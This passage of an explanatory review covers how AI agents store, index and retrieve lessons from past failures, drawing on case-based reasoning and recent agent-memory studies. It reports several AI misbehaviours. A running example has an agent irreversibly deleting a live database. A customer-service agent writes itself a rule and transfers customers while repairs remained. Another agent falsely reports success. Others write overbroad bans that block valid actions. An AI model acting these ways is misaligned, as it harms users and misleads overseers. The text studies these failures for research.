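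Recorded decisions also influenced Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Yao and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-6.1 Terra or in the largest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced their effect from 39 percentage points to 29, and warning it that they might be wrong reduced the effect to 22.

The facts of the past cases also affected the larger models. When the past cases had no recorded decision, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong cases than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. Having only ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience next to having none. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models either infer from the strong cases what the current request lacks or raise their standard for approval, but the results don't show which. If the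 same thing happens with lessons from failure, an agent that has just read about the loss of every customer record might consider a smaller deletion harmless.

Seeing past cases could also make good decisions worse. Three people judged a sample of the requests using only the policy. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol matched their agreed answer 95% of the time. When a keyword search supplied similar past cases with their correct decisions, agreement fell by 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers had picked requests on which DeepSeek's decisions varied, so past cases probably matter less in everyday decisions. The policies also gave the models a rule to apply, whereas an agent with a lesson from a failure often has only the past case.

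Accuracy scores can miss differences in how models compare cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and always answering "violation" would have been right in 77% of them. Two of the study's three set-ups matched that score exactly and the third got one more case right, but the quality of their reasoning differed markedly.

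### Do models represent factors internally?

If a language model is to identify the factors itself, it helps to know whether it represents them internally when it processes a description of a case. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 of CATO's factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley generated about 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor and about 900 that expressed none, then trained a simple classifier for each factor to detect it from the activations alone.

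The classifiers were almost perfect on new passages, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in all three models. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and Ashley also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. For each factor, a single well-chosen feature gave an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00.

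This doesn't show that the models understand the factors. A classifier that used only the words and pairs of words in the passages did almost as well, so the activations may just reflect wording. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing the models on passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. An agent faces the same difficulty with the word "staging", which can refer to a live database or a disposable one.

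In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single detector of both whether a competitor could reverse-engineer the information and whether the defendant had actually done so. A feature that responds to both factors can't by itself distinguish reverse-engineering that was possible from reverse-engineering that happened. The two larger models had separate features for these factors. The study also didn't test whether changing features changed the models' answers, so a factor might be detectable in a model's features without affecting its decision.

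### Working without hand-coded factors

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, divide the work between a language model and a program. The past cases stay as ordinary text, and only the new case needs a list of factors. For each past case, the language model decides whether the new case's factors cover everything in the text. If they do, it lists which of those factors the past case contains. The program then works out the decision from these lists.

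The program starts from a default decision and uses a past case only if the new case has all of the past case's factors. A more specific past case can override a less specific one with the opposite outcome. In the paper's example, a bank rejected a credit card applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and a low income but had worked steadily for years. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case doesn't apply because the new applicant lacks two of its factors, so the program follows the rejected case and rejects the new applicant.

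The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are now old models. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the program would have decided with perfect lists of factors. When the new application had all ten possible factors, the combined system with GPT-4o was right 98% or 96% of the time, depending on the default decision. Giving GPT-4o all the cases in a single prompt was right 18% or 80% of the time. When the application had only six factors, the single prompt did better: it was right 54% or 60% of the time, compared with 24% or 46% for the combined system.

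Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods matters most when a case has many factors. Another explanation is that relevance becomes trivial to judge. A new application with all ten factors covers every possible past case, so a model that always answers "relevant" is always right. With six factors, the chance that a past case is relevant is only 2⁶⁻¹⁰, or about 6%. The researchers report that the language models were biased towards calling past cases relevant, which would cause many errors with six factors but none with ten. With the single prompt, the models also sometimes just counted the factors for and against approval, even when told to ignore which side a factor favoured.

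An agent's store of lessons is much more like the six-factor test, because most old notes have nothing to do with the current task. Suppose an agent compares 200 notes with the task, and only one applies. If it always recognises the right note but wrongly accepts 5% of the others, it will accept about ten false analogies along with the one lesson it needs.

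## How should a failure be stored so that it comes to mind when needed?

An agent with 200 notes usually fetches a handful and judges only whether those apply to its task. A note that the search misses can't help, however good the agent's judgement is. Whether the search finds the right note depends largely on how the agent stored it.

Every system that reuses past cases has this problem. The case-based reasoning cycle ends with retaining a case and begins with retrieving one, so how a system stores a case affects whether it can find it later. A case's index is the set of features the system files it under. Hatalis and colleagues describe a case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and some background data, and their search compares a new task with the problem part. In the staging accident, the problem was a shortage of disk space on a database called "staging". If the accident is filed under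 that problem, it will come up in case A but probably not in case B.

Their rule for deciding which cases to keep also suits successes better than failures, because it scores a new case partly on how effective it was. Taken literally, this counts against storing an accident.

### Filing a failure under its explanation

Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, proposed a different index in *Dynamic Memory* (1982). In Schank's account, when events violate an expectation, people look for an explanation and file the memory under it. A later failure with the same explanation then brings the earlier one to mind. In one of Schank's examples, a man complains that his wife never cooks his steak as rare as he likes it. This reminds his listener of a barber in England, decades earlier, who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he asked. Though steak and haircuts have almost nothing in common, the explanation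 in both cases is that someone who could have done what was asked thought the request too extreme.

The experiments on story recall suggest that people have such distant remindings less often than Schank's examples imply. But Schank's student Kristian Hammond built a computer memory that works this way for CHEF, a program that creates Szechwan recipes by changing old ones. In *Case-based Planning*, Hammond (1986) treats a failed plan as a sign that the planner's knowledge of the world is wrong, so both the plan and the knowledge need repair.

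When a user asked for stir-fried beef with broccoli, CHEF took a recipe for beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. It tried the recipe in a simulated kitchen, where the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced the problem back through the rules of the simulation and found that meat gives off liquid when stir-fried, which collects in the pan and makes crisp vegetables soggy if they cook in it. CHEF repaired the recipe by having the beef and broccoli fried separately.

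CHEF then linked its memory of the failure to the combination of meat, a crisp vegetable and stir-frying. It could generalise from beef to any meat because the rule about liquid holds for all meat, but from broccoli only to crisp vegetables because the rule about sogginess holds only for those.

Later, a user asked for stir-fried chicken with snow peas. All three features were present, so CHEF predicted soggy snow peas before choosing a recipe and added avoiding them to its goals. CHEF files its successful recipes under the goals they meet and the problems they avoid, so the search returned the repaired beef and broccoli recipe, which CHEF could adapt by swapping both ingredients. The search did not return a recipe for chicken and green beans, which looks closer to the request but has everything cooked together. In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation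 of Failures*, Hammond (1986) calls this approach "anticipate and avoid", in contrast to the "create and debug" approach of other planners at the time.

A useful index has to consist of features that the planner can observe before it acts. CHEF indexes the failure by meat, a crisp vegetable and stir-frying, which are all in the request, rather than by its cause, liquid in the pan, which appears only once cooking has begun. In the staging accident, the agent didn't know that live services depended on the data, but it could have observed that it was about to delete data and that it had only a name as evidence that the data was disposable. If the accident were indexed by those two features, the agent would recall it in case B but not in case A, where the engineers' confirmation is better evidence than the name.

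### What the explanation requires

CHEF needs a causal model of cooking to choose these features. In another example, it adds strawberries to a soufflé recipe and the soufflé falls, because the fruit adds liquid that the recipe doesn't balance. CHEF marks both fruit in a soufflé and liquid in a soufflé as warnings. Without the rule about liquid, a program would have no basis for choosing these features over "strawberries", "red ingredients" or "desserts".

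With such a model, CHEF can learn from a single failure. But Hammond wrote the rules of the kitchen by hand, and CHEF used them to explain failures that the same rules had produced, so its explanations could hardly be wrong. A language model can suggest an explanation for almost any database accident, but the explanation may be wrong. A lesson stored under a wrong explanation will come up in the wrong situations, even if the search works perfectly.

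Seifert, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Case-Based Learning*, discussed using predictive features as an index. Needham and Begg found that people make more use of solutions they have tried to explain, which also fits Hammond's approach.

### Learning from a wrong retrieval

A planner can also correct its index after fetching the wrong case. Ihrig and Kambhampati's *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* describes a planner that does this for deliveries by air. Suppose it has stored a plan in which a plane picks up one package and takes it to an airport, and a new problem adds a second package. The planner can extend the old plan if the second package is on the plane's route, but not if it is off the route, because in this test no plane may visit an airport twice.

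The planner first follows the old plan and searches for a way to complete it. If every attempt fails, it traces the conflicts that ended them back to the facts of the new problem that caused them. In this example, the reason is an extra package for the same destination that is not already at the destination, in the plane or on the plane's route. The planner then solves the problem without the old plan and stores the solution directly beneath the old case, along with this reason. Whenever the reason holds again, the planner retrieves the new case instead of the old one. This is close to distinguishing a case in law, since the old case remains valid but now has a recorded exception.

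The total time for each set of 30 problems was:

| Packages to deliver | Similarity plus reasons for past failures | Similarity only | No past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 s | 34 s | 56 s |
| 3 | 146 s | 290 s | 402 s |
| 4 | 32 s | 916 s | 2,967 s |

These figures exaggerate the usual benefit, because Ihrig and Kambhampati tested only problems for which the most similar case had already failed at least once. But they also found that using the wrong past case can be slower than using none. In a second, artificial domain, the planner that used similarity alone took 41 seconds on the largest problems, while planning from scratch took 21 and the planner that used failure reasons took 3.

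This method can lead the planner to reject a case that would have worked, which is a missed analogy. The planner limits how far it searches, and when it works out why a case failed, it ignores attempts that ended only because they reached the limit. The reason it records can therefore be too broad. Ihrig and Kambhampati found that this made no practical difference in their tests. The planner also has to retrieve the wrong case at least once before it learns anything, which wastes some computing time, but a company that learned the same way could lose its database.

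### The case that is easiest to adapt

In the mid-1990s, Smyth and Keane argued in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* that a problem-solver needs a case it can easily adapt, and that similarity is only a stand-in for this. Their program, Déjà Vu, writes control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. It adapts old software using small units of knowledge called specialists. One specialist, for example, turns a program for a one-speed vehicle into a program for a two-speed vehicle.

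Déjà Vu uses these specialists during the search as well as afterwards. It first discards every case that has no specialist in common with the new problem. It then pairs features of the old and new problems only where a specialist can turn one into the other, and drops any case that leaves part of the new problem unpaired. Finally, it estimates how much work it would take to adapt each remaining case, including repairs for side effects. For instance, a faster vehicle uses more power and might run out before it arrives.

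Smyth and Keane compared Déjà Vu with a standard similarity search on 45 problems. When all 45 stored cases came from the same mill layout, the standard search found the most adaptable case 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, it did so only 12% of the time. It kept choosing cases that involved the same vehicles and locations as the new problem, although cases from other layouts were often easier to adapt. Déjà Vu found the most adaptable case every time in both tests.

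That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same adaptation knowledge guides the search and largely determines which case counts as easiest to adapt. The time saved is better evidence. With 100 stored cases, Déjà Vu solved all 45 problems in about 120 seconds, compared with 280 for a version that had the same specialists but searched by similarity. Déjà Vu's search didn't become much slower as the collection grew, because search time depended mainly on the number of adaptable cases, roughly a tenth of the total or less.

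How easily a past case can be adapted is a better guide for choosing solutions than for choosing warnings. In case A, the staging note needs no adaptation because the script and the database are the same as before, but it is the wrong advice. Déjà Vu would reject the note only if someone had listed the engineers' confirmation as a feature of the new problem that an old case must match.

### Searching by the meaning of a text

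Older case-based systems usually measured similarity feature by feature. Hatalis and colleagues give the general formula as

sim(*q*, *c*) = Σ *wⱼ* × simⱼ(*q*, *c*), summed over the features *j*,

where *q* is the new problem, *c* is a stored case, simⱼ is how well they match on feature *j*, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that feature.

Suppose the features are the label, the tool, whether the action deletes data, and whether live services need the data. Case A matches the staging accident on all but the last, and case B matches it on only the last two. With equal weights of 0.25, case A scores 0.75 and case B scores 0.5. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, case A scores 0.5 and case B scores 0.8. The weights therefore determine which case ranks first, and someone has to choose them. Even the better weights give case A half the maximum score, although the accident would not have happened without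 the feature that case A lacks. When scores are added, a match on one feature can make up for a mismatch on another, whereas CHEF predicts a failure only if every feature in the combination is present.

Most current agents avoid choosing features by using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

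cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|).

It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Comparing embeddings works for any text and needs no list of features, but it also means there are no feature weights to adjust. An embedding summarises a whole text, and most of the words in a task description are about its topic, so similarity mostly reflects topic. Suppose, as a toy example, that each text has 3 units of topic and 1 unit of operation. Two texts on the same topic with opposite operations are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Two texts with the same operation but unrelated topics are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and their cosine is only 1/10 = 0.1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and don't separate topic from operation so neatly, but they also tend to reflect topic more than operation. Zhu,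 Li and colleagues (2026) report in *STRATA* that "heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" come out as highly similar.

The timing of the search matters too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which makes one embedding from the task's instructions and the beginning of the agent's first observation, then uses it to fetch up to five past records. Including the observation helps to separate tasks with the same goal but different starting situations. But if the agent in case B learns only at its twentieth step that live services read from the bucket, the embedding won't reflect that discovery.

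### Same project, wrong operation

A shared topic can lead a memory search to return an experience from a different kind of task. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to check the numbers in a research paper called *Unveiling Ruby*, including survey counts, approval rates and a statistic for agreement between raters. Its memory search returned a past success with the same paper and code repository. In that earlier task, however, the agent had matched the paper's description of its data processing to the code, which involves none of the same checks.

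The agent found the reported agreement figures and noticed that some input files were missing. But it didn't redo the arithmetic behind the approval rates, check the rounding of another figure, or inspect how the script converted its labels. It scored 0.333 out of 1. Tan and colleagues conclude that a useful memory must record the operation and its checks, not just the project.

They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur. It also doesn't prove that the old case caused the omissions, since a small model might have skipped the same checks without it. On average, the same kind of memory helped a little. With the small model Gemma 4 E4B, it raised scores on a long series of research tasks by about 2.5 points out of 100.

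### Newer ways to index lessons

Some recent systems still use embeddings but change the text they embed. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) stores a "when to use" field with each lesson and compares the new task with that field alone. The field resembles an applicability condition but may only name a topic. One of the paper's examples is for users who want to "assess the current market status" and make trading decisions. The agent can match a task to that description, but the description includes no condition the agent could check to rule the lesson out.

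Zhu and colleagues add tags for the application, the operation and the object. Their retrieval score gives 65% of the weight to embeddings, 30% to the overlap in tags and 5% to shared words. If no stored item scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory. Removing the tags lowered the average result across four benchmarks from 72.9 to 59.8, more than removing any other part of the system. Worse retrieval explains only some of that loss, because the system also uses the retrieval score to decide which memories to merge or delete.

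Tags can lower the wrong memory's score without preventing its retrieval. Heating tin and cooling tin share one tag of three, so the tags contribute 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the texts are nearly identical, the score falls only from about 1 to about 0.8, far above the cutoff. Zhu and colleagues therefore also link memories with opposite operations, so that retrieving one brings up a warning not to confuse it with the other. Without these links, the score on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, fell from 96.7 to 78.7. On web tasks, which have few opposite operations, it fell by only 1.8 points. The ScienceWorld test had just 23 tasks, and the list of opposites has only two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete. The tags would not help in case A, where the operation and the object are the same as in the accident.

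Another approach is to index a lesson by the obstacle it helps to overcome. At every step of a task, *InsightEmb* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model trained on mathematics problems to find the rule that would help an agent make progress. In one household simulation, an agent has to put a hot potato in the fridge. When the agent hasn't yet found a potato, an ordinary embedding search returns advice about heating, while the *InsightEmb* model returns advice about searching.

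Their results, with a small model as the agent and the rules stored in bundles, were:

| Retrieval method | Household tasks completed | Online shopping score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary embeddings | 54.3% | 18.4% |
| InsightEmb | 60.7% | 31.7% |

In the shopping tasks, ordinary retrieval noticeably hurt the agent's performance, and the better method did little more than avoid that harm. Chung and colleagues think most of the stored shopping advice was unhelpful, in which case even a good search can do no better than give the agent no advice.

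*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes the closest successor to Schank's idea, a memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The memory stores examples of recovery from errors separately and labels each with a type of failure. When the agent judges that it has gone wrong, the system blocks its next action, identifies the type of failure, and fetches examples with the same label. The labels can connect failures on screens that look nothing alike. But the search begins only after the agent recognises that something is wrong, so the warning would often come too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. CHEF, by contrast, predicted the soggy snow peas from the request alone.

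*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls retrieval by cause largely unexplored and suggests that agents store with each record a link to the earlier event that caused it. An agent investigating lost customer records could then follow the links back to the cleanup script and the mislabelled database, even if the error message mentioned neither. The links would help the agent explain the staging accident, but in case B they wouldn't remind it of that accident, because nothing has gone wrong yet for it to trace.

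## What goes wrong when AI agents write lessons from their failures?

Filing or linking failures by cause works only if someone has identified the cause. CHEF could identify causes because its programmer had written the rules of its kitchen, but an agent working on real software has to infer the cause of a failure from a log of its own actions.

ReasoningBank is a typical method for turning an agent's failures into lessons. When a run fails, a language model receives the task and the log of what the agent did. Its instructions, which Nakayashiki (2026) reprints in *Lessons from Luck*, are to work out why the run failed and then write at most three notes that would prevent the failure. Each note has a title, a sentence on when to use it and a few sentences of advice. Before a later task, the system fetches the relevant notes and adds them to the agent's prompt.

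After the staging accident, the model might blame the wrong cause and write "the cleanup script has a bug, so install the latest version first". An agent that followed this note would install the latest version and still delete the live database. Or the model might identify the right cause but leave it out of the note, writing only "never run the cleanup script on staging". Careful judgement later can't fix either note, because neither records the real cause.

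### Learning from failures alone

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that started with no lessons and could learn only from failed runs, which a hidden checker identified. The researchers gave each model a series of tasks, each of which it had already failed three times. The agents saw error messages and other results of their actions, but not their scores, the correct answers or whether a run had failed.

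The study compared three methods, none of which changes the model's weights. ReasoningBank adds notes to a growing collection. SkillOpt edits a single document of instructions and accepts an edit only if the agent then does better on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness keeps general strategies alongside procedures for particular kinds of task, and records the evidence for each new lesson and the conditions under which it may apply. The study tested ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but tested the most expensive ones with only some of the methods. The four environments were simulated household chores, customer service, working copies of websites, and an online shop.

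After each update, the agents retried the tasks they had just failed. The researchers also tested the lessons on held-out tasks, which played no part in the learning. The agents fixed some of their failures, but their held-out results mostly stayed flat or fell. On the websites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries succeeded. On one of them, a discussion forum, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 11.1% of its retries, but the number of held-out tasks it solved fell from 15 to 13 out of 27. In the online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average held-out score fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100 with Evo-Harness. Some results improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B's score with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 in the same shop. Extending the household test to 800 failed tasks didn't change the overall pattern.

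A loss of two tasks out of 27 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is how often the pattern recurs across models and methods. Some retries might also have succeeded without a lesson.

When held-out results are flat, the lessons may have had nothing to apply to, because the researchers didn't choose held-out tasks that contained the causes of earlier failures. In that case, the agents didn't miss an analogy. Falling results are more worrying because they suggest that agents applied lessons where they didn't fit, or that the extra advice distracted them.

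### Four errors in the lessons

Three annotators compared failed runs with the lessons agents wrote from them and found four kinds of error. The runs used Qwen3.5-27B with all three methods and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. The table gives the share of updates that contained each kind of error, as a range across eight combinations of method and environment for Qwen and three for GPT. An update could contain several errors.

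| Error in the lesson | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a step that contributed to the failure as a success | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Blames the wrong cause | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Drops a condition or overstates how certain something is | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Turns an unsupported judgement into a harmful instruction | 33–43% | 23–27% |

In one household task, an agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent the first 20 searching ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there while it looked for the lamp, and ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised searching every container of one type before moving on to the next.

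Another agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page. It stopped at "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" and reported success. In its lesson, it wrote that it should confirm the current page by looking at the filters and navigation links. It had already done that, and failed because it accepted a page with a similar name.

The online shop accepts a new search only after the user clicks "Back to Search". After forgetting to do this, one agent wrote that it must *always* click the button when it is on a results page. An agent that followed this rule could never open a product.

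In the most harmful example, a customer service agent wrote after a failed call that if a customer still can't find a setting after three explanations, it should stop and transfer the call to a human. In two later calls, the agent cited this note and transferred the customer while there were still repairs to try. In one of those calls, the agent had caused the confusion itself by telling the customer to look for menu items that were actually the names of its own diagnostic tools. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the calls without the note, so it isn't certain that the calls would have gone better.

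The first error may be more common in this study than in ordinary use, because nobody told the agents that their runs had failed. An agent that has just deleted a company's records is unlikely to call the run a success, but it could still blame the wrong cause or leave a condition out of the lesson.

### Why correct lessons may not help

Removing the faulty lessons didn't solve the problem. In five set-ups, the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures in every set-up, but in four, the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons.

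Zhao and colleagues found that even the correct lessons were tied to the particular steps and conditions of the original task. A note that "the staging database on this server is live" would also be correct but narrow. It would prevent a repeat of the accident until the engineers fixed the mix-up, but it would not help with the storage bucket in case B.

With Qwen3.5-27B, learning from successful runs improved held-out results more than learning from failures did, and a mixture of the two usually came in between. Showing the agent the official verdict on its failures brought only limited gains, as did letting it return to the environment for up to 20 more turns to investigate. The researchers think successes help more because they show a whole sequence of actions that works, while a failure shows what went wrong.

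One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups learned from different tasks as well as different outcomes, because the successful runs came from tasks the model had already solved three times out of three. Average success on new tasks is also a poor measure of how well an agent avoids rare disasters. A hundred successful cleanups would teach an agent how to run the script well, but not that a "staging" label can be wrong.

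### Lessons from bad luck

Sometimes an agent should learn nothing from a failure, because it made a good decision and was unlucky. Nakayashiki tested whether models can recognize such cases, using 256 invented scenarios, each with a recurring task and two tools that could do it. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other only 50–70%. In the latest run, an agent had chosen the better tool but hit a temporary error. A model followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson about this run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

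Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log and the failure were the same in both cases.

In one scenario, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs (84.7%) and the worse one in 196 (53.7%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 84.4%, which is no reason to switch. The wrong label in the staging accident was much stronger evidence, because wrong labels should be very rare in a well-run company.

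Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a reasonable lesson in this scenario, which was to try the other backup tool "in the same run" if one fails. But the agent in the next session used this lesson to choose its *first* tool in a new run, ignoring the condition the lesson included. The study can't separate the harm done by writing bad lessons from the harm done by misreading good ones.

After reading the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one scenario, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised staying with the better tool.

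Some switches may have been reasonable. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log included no information about whether failures were independent, and about 4 when it included a statement that they were. Without that statement, a recent error could mean that the tool is still broken. However, agents given the irrelevant note saw the same error and almost never switched.

Lessons from lucky successes, where the worse tool had happened to work, made almost no difference to the next choice. Failures may do more damage because ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for them, which ask why the run failed and how to prevent it, so the model looks for something to change. Nakayashiki tried a single set of instructions for both outcomes, which let the model say that nothing needed to change. This cut the 11.6% to 3.1%. The figure fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki kept the original instructions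 but asked the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. Neither change made much difference for Mistral Large 4. Both might also suppress lessons that agents need, which the test could not check because none of its failures was a sign of a lasting fault.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter prompt. The model may store a lesson only if something in the log connects a choice to progress or to an avoided error. If a failure is unexplained, the model must store nothing. Under a rule like this, an agent that knew only that customer records had vanished would have to investigate before writing a note.

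### How one failure became a ban

Agents also write lessons that are much broader than their evidence supports. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games with hidden rules that a model is unlikely to know from its training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times, and their scores are percentages of a reference score, usually the best possible or best known.

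Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) among 11 models using the same agent software, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved fastest, by 6.3 points per round. The best human players' peak scores averaged 84.3 across the games, compared with 81.8 for the best agent. But the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 people for each game, and the average participant's peak was 43.6.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of carrying experience from one round to the next. These are averages over Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini:

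| What the agent keeps | Average score | Change per round |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records of earlier rounds | 44.5 | +3.0 |
| A prompt and a helper program, revised after each round (EvoTest) | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| Short lessons after each round (Reflexion) | 41.2 | +2.4 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 39.3 | +1.8 |
| Workflows from successful rounds | 34.6 | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 33.0 | −0.1 |

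Keeping the complete records was at least as good as the more elaborate methods on both measures, but its lead was small and didn't hold for every model. With Opus 5, EvoTest averaged 51.3, against 48.2 for keeping the complete records. EvoTest and Reflexion also reached slightly higher peak scores on average.

A written rule can hold an agent back, as happened in GemForge, a game where players fuse gems to make more valuable ones. In one run with EvoTest and Opus 5, the agent fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. A later version of its prompt told it never to fuse gems of the second or third tier, which ruled out combinations it had never tested, including one that works. Its score stuck at 83 points out of a possible 791. In another run, where Opus 5 kept its history in an ongoing session, it also decided after a failed fusion to "never combine tier-3 gems", and it kept repeating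 a plan worth 426 points. So keeping the history doesn't prevent overgeneralisation, though it preserves the evidence that could correct it.

The ban is also a case of the hot stove effect, because an agent that obeys it never tests it.

In half of the games, details such as characters or menus change every round while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per round in these games, compared with 4.9 when the details stayed fixed. The gap was much smaller for Opus 5, which improved by 3.5 points per round with changing details and 4.1 with fixed ones. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving whatever was first on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king had rejected some of those dishes. Opus 5 worked out which features he liked and looked for them in each new menu.

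### Errors that survive deletion

Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a loop called error reproduction, in which a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent records those actions, and it later derives the same rule from the records.

Suppose the agent follows its mistaken note and installs the latest version of the cleanup script before each of its next 20 cleanups. All 20 go well, because the databases happen to be disposable. An engineer then notices that the note is wrong and deletes it. The next time the agent looks for patterns in its logs, it finds 20 successful cleanups that all began with an update, and it writes the note again.

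Under the proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, the agent stores records of past runs and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, it retrieves similar runs and chooses whether to read them as they are, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. After the task, it discards any guidance it wrote.

To choose among the four, it gives each a score:

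score(*m*) = *r*(*m*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*(*m*)).

Here *r*(*m*) is how well option *m* did on similar past tasks, minus a small penalty if it needed an extra call to the model. *N* is the number of those tasks, *n*(*m*) is how many of them used option *m*, and *c* controls how much the agent experiments. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried. In the paper's illustration, *N* is 10 and *c* is 0.5. Writing warnings had an average success rate of 0.85 over two attempts. Subtracting the penalty of 0.20 leaves 0.65, and adding the second term gives a score of 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four options.

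The researchers tested this with three open models on household chores, online shopping and simulated science experiments. These were the average success rates on held-out tasks:

| What the agent stores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Rules and records | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

A more direct test compared agents that wrote guidance in the same way but either kept or discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. The gain was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with keeping. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gain was only 3 to 7 percentage points.

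The evidence for the loop is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But this could happen even if no error was passed on, since an agent may retrieve the same kinds of rules whenever a task is hard. Anti-Persistence doesn't fully break the loop, because the records still contain actions that resulted from earlier guidance.

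Stored rules can help if they are correct. On 30 tasks in everyday apps, the success rate was 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones.

### Rules or records?

Other evidence favours general lessons. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming task. With GPT-5 mini, the average success rate on six benchmarks was 52.3% without memories. It rose to 53.4% with detailed logs of commands and results, 54.6% with summaries, and 56.0% with general insights that left out file names and other details.

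One agent working from a log copied a command that no longer worked with the installed version of a software library, even though the log showed the error message. By contrast, an insight from one program about writing quick tests for every fix helped an agent repair an unrelated program.

These differences are small. The largest gain from insights on any benchmark was 8.3 points, equivalent to solving one more task out of twelve. Kim and colleagues also found that the most general insights scored only 1.1 points higher than the most specific ones. Still, *REM* (2026) cites a separate study in which abstract procedures carried over more reliably than detailed logs.

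The two sets of results are compatible because the studies differed in how similar the past cases were to the current ones. In *Learn2Play Bench* and *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the records came from the same game or the same kind of task, so many of their details still applied. Kim and colleagues used memories from one kind of programming in another, where most details were useless or misleading. The insights that helped were mainly working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it and testing it afterwards. Only 5.5% of the gains came from reusing a particular algorithm or strategy.

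An agent loses little by forgetting where it learned a habit like testing every fix, because the habit is useful almost everywhere. The staging lesson is different because it depends on what the label referred to and which services used the data. *Learning to Remember* warns that procedures lose the evidence that justified them, so an agent may store a shortcut that worked in only one test as a general skill. The more conditions a lesson depends on, the more useful it is to keep the original record.

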